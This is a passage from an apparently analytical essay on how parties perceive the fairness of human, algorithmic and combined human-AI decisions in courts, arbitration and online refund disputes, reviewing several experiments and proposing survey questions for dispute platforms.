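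On paper, this requires more than a person's presence. Judges and staff would be trained on AI's errors and biases, and an officer who made a bad decision would be responsible for it and couldn't blame the AI. Such measures are needed. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of India condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI as if it were a precedent.

But the yearly audits in the draft examine the AI systems, not how well people check them. The draft also makes a large exception to the general duty to verify AI output with reasonable care. The officer responsible for using the tool may skip verification by recording the reasons in writing, and the draft doesn't specify what counts as a good reason.

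## Whether the parties see a combined decision as fair

A buyer who loses a refund dispute usually can't tell whether the reviewer read the file or just signed the algorithm's draft. They judge the fairness of the process from the result, the reasons they received and what the company told them about who decided. An audit of the same file might lead to a very different conclusion.

Whether the parties see a procedure as fair still matters. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) points to research showing that people comply and cooperate more readily when they think a procedure is fair. Officials who expect public distrust may also avoid a tool that would improve their decisions. Distrust has an even more direct effect in mediation, where a party who distrusts the process can refuse to settle. One can also think it right in itself to use procedures that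 the people subject to them consider fair.

But a decision that seems fair may still be wrong. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Either a human made the decision, an algorithm made it, or a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. People thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer removed that gap, even when the reviewer hardly looked at the case.

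Reviewer B in the previous section added more errors than they removed, but given these results, people would probably rate B's decisions about as fair as a careful judge's. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warned of this danger, which they called human-washing.

The reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. According to a seminar abstract of an earlier version, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the gap between human and robot courts was also smaller among Black participants than among white ones. Black participants may have had less confidence in human courts to begin with, though the abstract gives no reason.

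### Two experiments that disagree

Two smaller experiments from 2026 reached opposite results about combined decisions. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision, and varied whether they described it as made by a human, an AI or both. People rated an AI judge's decision lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness (how the decider treats the people involved). They rated a combined decision about the same as a human one.

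In *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*, Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026) studied ethically sensitive decisions with 224 people. Participants rated decisions made by a human and an AI together as less procedurally fair than decisions made by either alone. Explanations raised the ratings somewhat for all three, but combined decisions still rated lowest. Perceived benevolence, or how much the decision-maker seems to care about the people affected, accounted for most of the difference. Merz and colleagues call the reaction "Hybrid Dysphoria", a discomfort at not knowing what the person did and what the AI did.

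Both experiments measured procedural fairness, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Chance may explain part of it. If Demir and colleagues divided people evenly, about 88 rated each kind of decision, and the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed it if people thought the combined decision somewhat less fair than the human one. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the ranking of the AI's decision, which was rated least fair in one experiment and fairer than the combined decision in the other.

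The type of decision may matter too. A judge has a familiar role, and keeps it when consulting an algorithm. When the person involved in a decision has no such familiar role, people may wonder whether that person used the algorithm to avoid responsibility. But a non-legal setting can't be the whole explanation. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, describe a study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach of predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants thought decisions that combined an algorithm with a lot of human involvement were fairer than purely algorithmic ones, and they thought purely human decisions were somewhat unfair.

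Participants in Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' study evaluated a human with final authority, and a vaguer description of "collaboration" could well get a worse reaction. This fits the discomfort that Merz and colleagues describe, but testing it would take an experiment that keeps the case the same and varies only how clearly the text says who had final authority. For courts and arbitration, the larger study deserves more weight. A platform whose reviewers really have final authority should say so plainly.

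### When the news is bad

The experiments by Chen, Demir and Merz and their colleagues compare decision-makers, but a party in a dispute also cares about winning. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) presents six experiments with more than 2,500 people, including business students in Asia and working adults from around the world. Participants imagined a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake. In one scenario, a colleague had taken credit for their work, and in another, they had unintentionally caused an accident. They then learned that a manager or an AI had decided for or against them.

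People thought an unfavourable decision was fairer if it came from an AI, but it hardly mattered who had made a favourable one. According to a summary by HKUST, they were also more likely to accept an unfavourable decision from an AI, though a brief reminder that AI can be biased weakened the effect. People may suspect a manager of having favourites and assume that an AI has none.

If buyers accept an AI's refusal because they assume it is neutral, those who lose a dispute will complain less, which a company might welcome. But more wrong refusals will also go unnoticed.

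The finding also doesn't hold everywhere. Henning and Langenbach's participants read a letter refusing a child a daycare place, and they rated the refusal as less fair when it was automated. They were judging a stranger's case, and the decider was a public authority rather than a boss. Either difference might explain the contrast. In Esch, Fares and colleagues' *AI-Based Decision Making*, 329 people received topics for a university course and heard that either a lecturer or an AI had allocated the topics. Their reactions depended on whether they liked the result, not on who had decided.

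In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) used a game in which players who contributed too little to a common fund could be punished. Players found human and algorithmic penalties about equally fair, except that they saw a human who chose a milder penalty as fairer. Perhaps people value a human decision-maker partly for the chance of mercy, which would fit the role of benevolence in Merz and colleagues' results.

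All four studies compare a human with an algorithm, so they can't show whether a losing party would take a combined decision better or worse than one made by either alone.

### Reasons and a chance to speak

Henning and Langenbach also tested what a decision letter should contain. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with giving no reason.

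| Reason in the letter | Daycare example | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of rules | The authority applied the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | Places depend on capacity, distance and the starting date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | Centres further away could have led to an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause of the result | The centres you chose have no places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

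The two kinds of reasons that addressed the particular case helped most. They helped automated decisions more than human ones, cutting the gap between the two from about 0.5 points to about 0.2.

In the first row, a sentence saying only that the authority followed the rules made the decision seem fairer, even though it explained nothing. A language model can also write a specific, readable reason for a wrong refusal as easily as for a right one. Better reasons help a party only if they are true and the party can use them, for example to find the mistake and appeal.

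In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*) found that a hearing before an AI judge and decisions that were easier to interpret also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that, in this research, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the AI judge's lower rating and the chance to be heard for only 2 per cent, although one might expect a hearing to matter because people want to tell their side. If that is right, AI judges may come to seem fairer simply because people start to believe they are accurate.

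### Which part of the work the algorithm does

Barysė and Sarel asked people in Lithuania how much automation would best ensure a fair verdict at each of four stages of a judge's work. They tabulate the answers of 269 people, who chose from five levels ranging from fully manual to fully automated.

| Stage | Manual or low | Intermediate | High or full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 30% | 39% | 29% |
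| Analysing it | 63% | 19% | 17% |
| Choosing the decision | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| Carrying it out, such as writing the verdict | 64% | 17% | 19% |

People wanted more automation in gathering information than in any later stage. Hardly anyone wanted full automation at any stage, but fewer than a fifth wanted none. The 53 legal professionals were more sceptical than other respondents about automating the last stage. Barysė and Sarel suggest that this group may know something from experience, or may want to protect their income.

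These answers suggest that parties would be more comfortable with the American Arbitration Association's AI writing a timeline than drafting the award. But the respondents were a convenience sample answering general questions, and only 24 of them said they had been litigants.

### People with a case of their own

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who imagined a decision. *Factors in Fairness and Emotion in Online Case Resolution Systems* (2017) instead surveyed 209 litigants who had recently used a court's online system. They were more likely to see the process as fair if they found the system easy to use, got a better outcome or thought the procedure was just. The study didn't test AI, and it can't show what caused these links. For example, people who win may remember the system as easier to use.

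In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, Park (2026) came closer to a real process by taking 1,000 people in South Korea through an online mediation in which AI either acted as a chatbot mediator or drafted the proposed settlement. Participants were sceptical at first, but much less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal. They judged AI-drafted proposals fairer and more accurate than human ones. According to an earlier abstract of the paper (2025), however, neither use of AI significantly changed people's willingness to accept the proposal or their satisfaction with the mediation.

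Park's results on explanations also differ from Henning and Langenbach's. Park found that case-specific explanations backfired when a human had written the proposal, and that general ones increased acceptance only when a chatbot was mediating. The difference may arise because people who can still reject a proposal feel pressured by an explanation that would reassure them about a decision already made.

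No trial seems to have assigned real disputes at random to a human, an algorithm or both, and then asked the parties how fair the process was. Field trials have mostly studied other questions. Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam (2025), in *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India*, randomised the use of chatbots on a platform for community-based legal forums to study efficiency. A field experiment registered as *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* planned to give a Chinese mediation centre predictions of which cases would settle.

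### Is a party owed a human decider?

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle whether a party has a right to a human decision. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy ask this question about a future in which algorithms perform as well as people. They are concerned less with outcomes than with what it means, for individuals and for society, to go through a legal process without dealing with a human third party.

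The argument is strongest where the decider has power over someone. A court can take a person's wages or home, and the loser can reasonably ask that responsibility rest with someone who can understand what the loss means, could have decided otherwise, and can be held to account. An algorithm with a lower error rate doesn't meet this demand, just as a correct verdict doesn't make up for a judge who slept through the trial. Justice Sheehan took a similar view of arbitration when he annulled the Quebec award.

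This argument also counts against many combined decisions. If a reviewer signs drafts without thinking about them, the party can blame a named person, but still no person has judged the case. Anyone who defends human review on this ground should want reviewers to have the time and authority to reach their own view.

The opposing argument starts by comparing AI with what human deciders actually provide. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar, compares it with human judging and notes that AI seems to promise greater fairness, access to justice and legal certainty, although he also examines its risks for equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association also sees gains for parties, including speed.

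The strongest version of this reply is also about what parties are owed. A right to a human judge is worth little to someone who waits years for a hearing or can't afford to bring the claim. People who lose because of delay, cost or the judge they were assigned have a complaint too, as do people who lose because a reviewer less accurate than the algorithm overruled it.

Fairness ratings can't settle the question for either side, because people might be content with a token reviewer when they are owed a real one, or might distrust an algorithm that would treat them better. The stakes seem a better guide. For a 60-dollar refund, most people need only a quick automated answer and an easy way to have a human decide afresh. When someone could lose a home, there is a much stronger argument for a decision by a human who has worked through the file, and a long queue is a reason to hire more judges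 as well as to automate. In arbitration, the parties can also choose for themselves, provided that the choice isn't buried in a contract that one of them wrote.

### What to ask the parties

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Researchers Can Help Courts Understand Whether Litigants Think the Civil Legal System* (2021) advises courts to survey people once their cases conclude. Courts should promise anonymity and make sure nobody fears repercussions for a bad review. But by then people know the result, which affects their answers, so a platform should also ask a few questions before it announces the decision. The person deciding the case must not see the replies.

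| Question | When to ask | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Could you submit everything you thought mattered? | Before and after | Whether people felt heard, and how far the result changes their memory of it |
| Does the summary include your main point? | Before | A gap that someone can still correct |
| Who do you think makes the final decision? | Before | Whether the party has understood the AI's part |
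| Would you wait 30 more days for a decision made without AI? | Before | How much a purely human decision is worth to them |
| Did the reasons answer your main point? | After | Whether the reasons dealt with this case |
| Did the people involved try to do what was right? | After | Perceived benevolence |
| Will you accept the decision or challenge it? | After | Whether perceived fairness affects what people do |

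The platform should report winners' and losers' ratings separately. Suppose buyers who win rate the process 6 out of 7 and buyers who lose rate it 4. In the earlier example, an AI's drafts reduced the share of buyers who won from 50 to 35 per cent. That would lower the average rating from 5.0 to 4.7, even though winners and losers each felt the same as before. A company could also raise the average misleadingly by granting every refund.

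For disputes that experts have labelled, the platform can also compare the fairness ratings of buyers it rightly refused with those of buyers it wrongly refused. If both groups rate the process equally fair, the platform cannot use the ratings to detect mistakes and has to look for them in the files.
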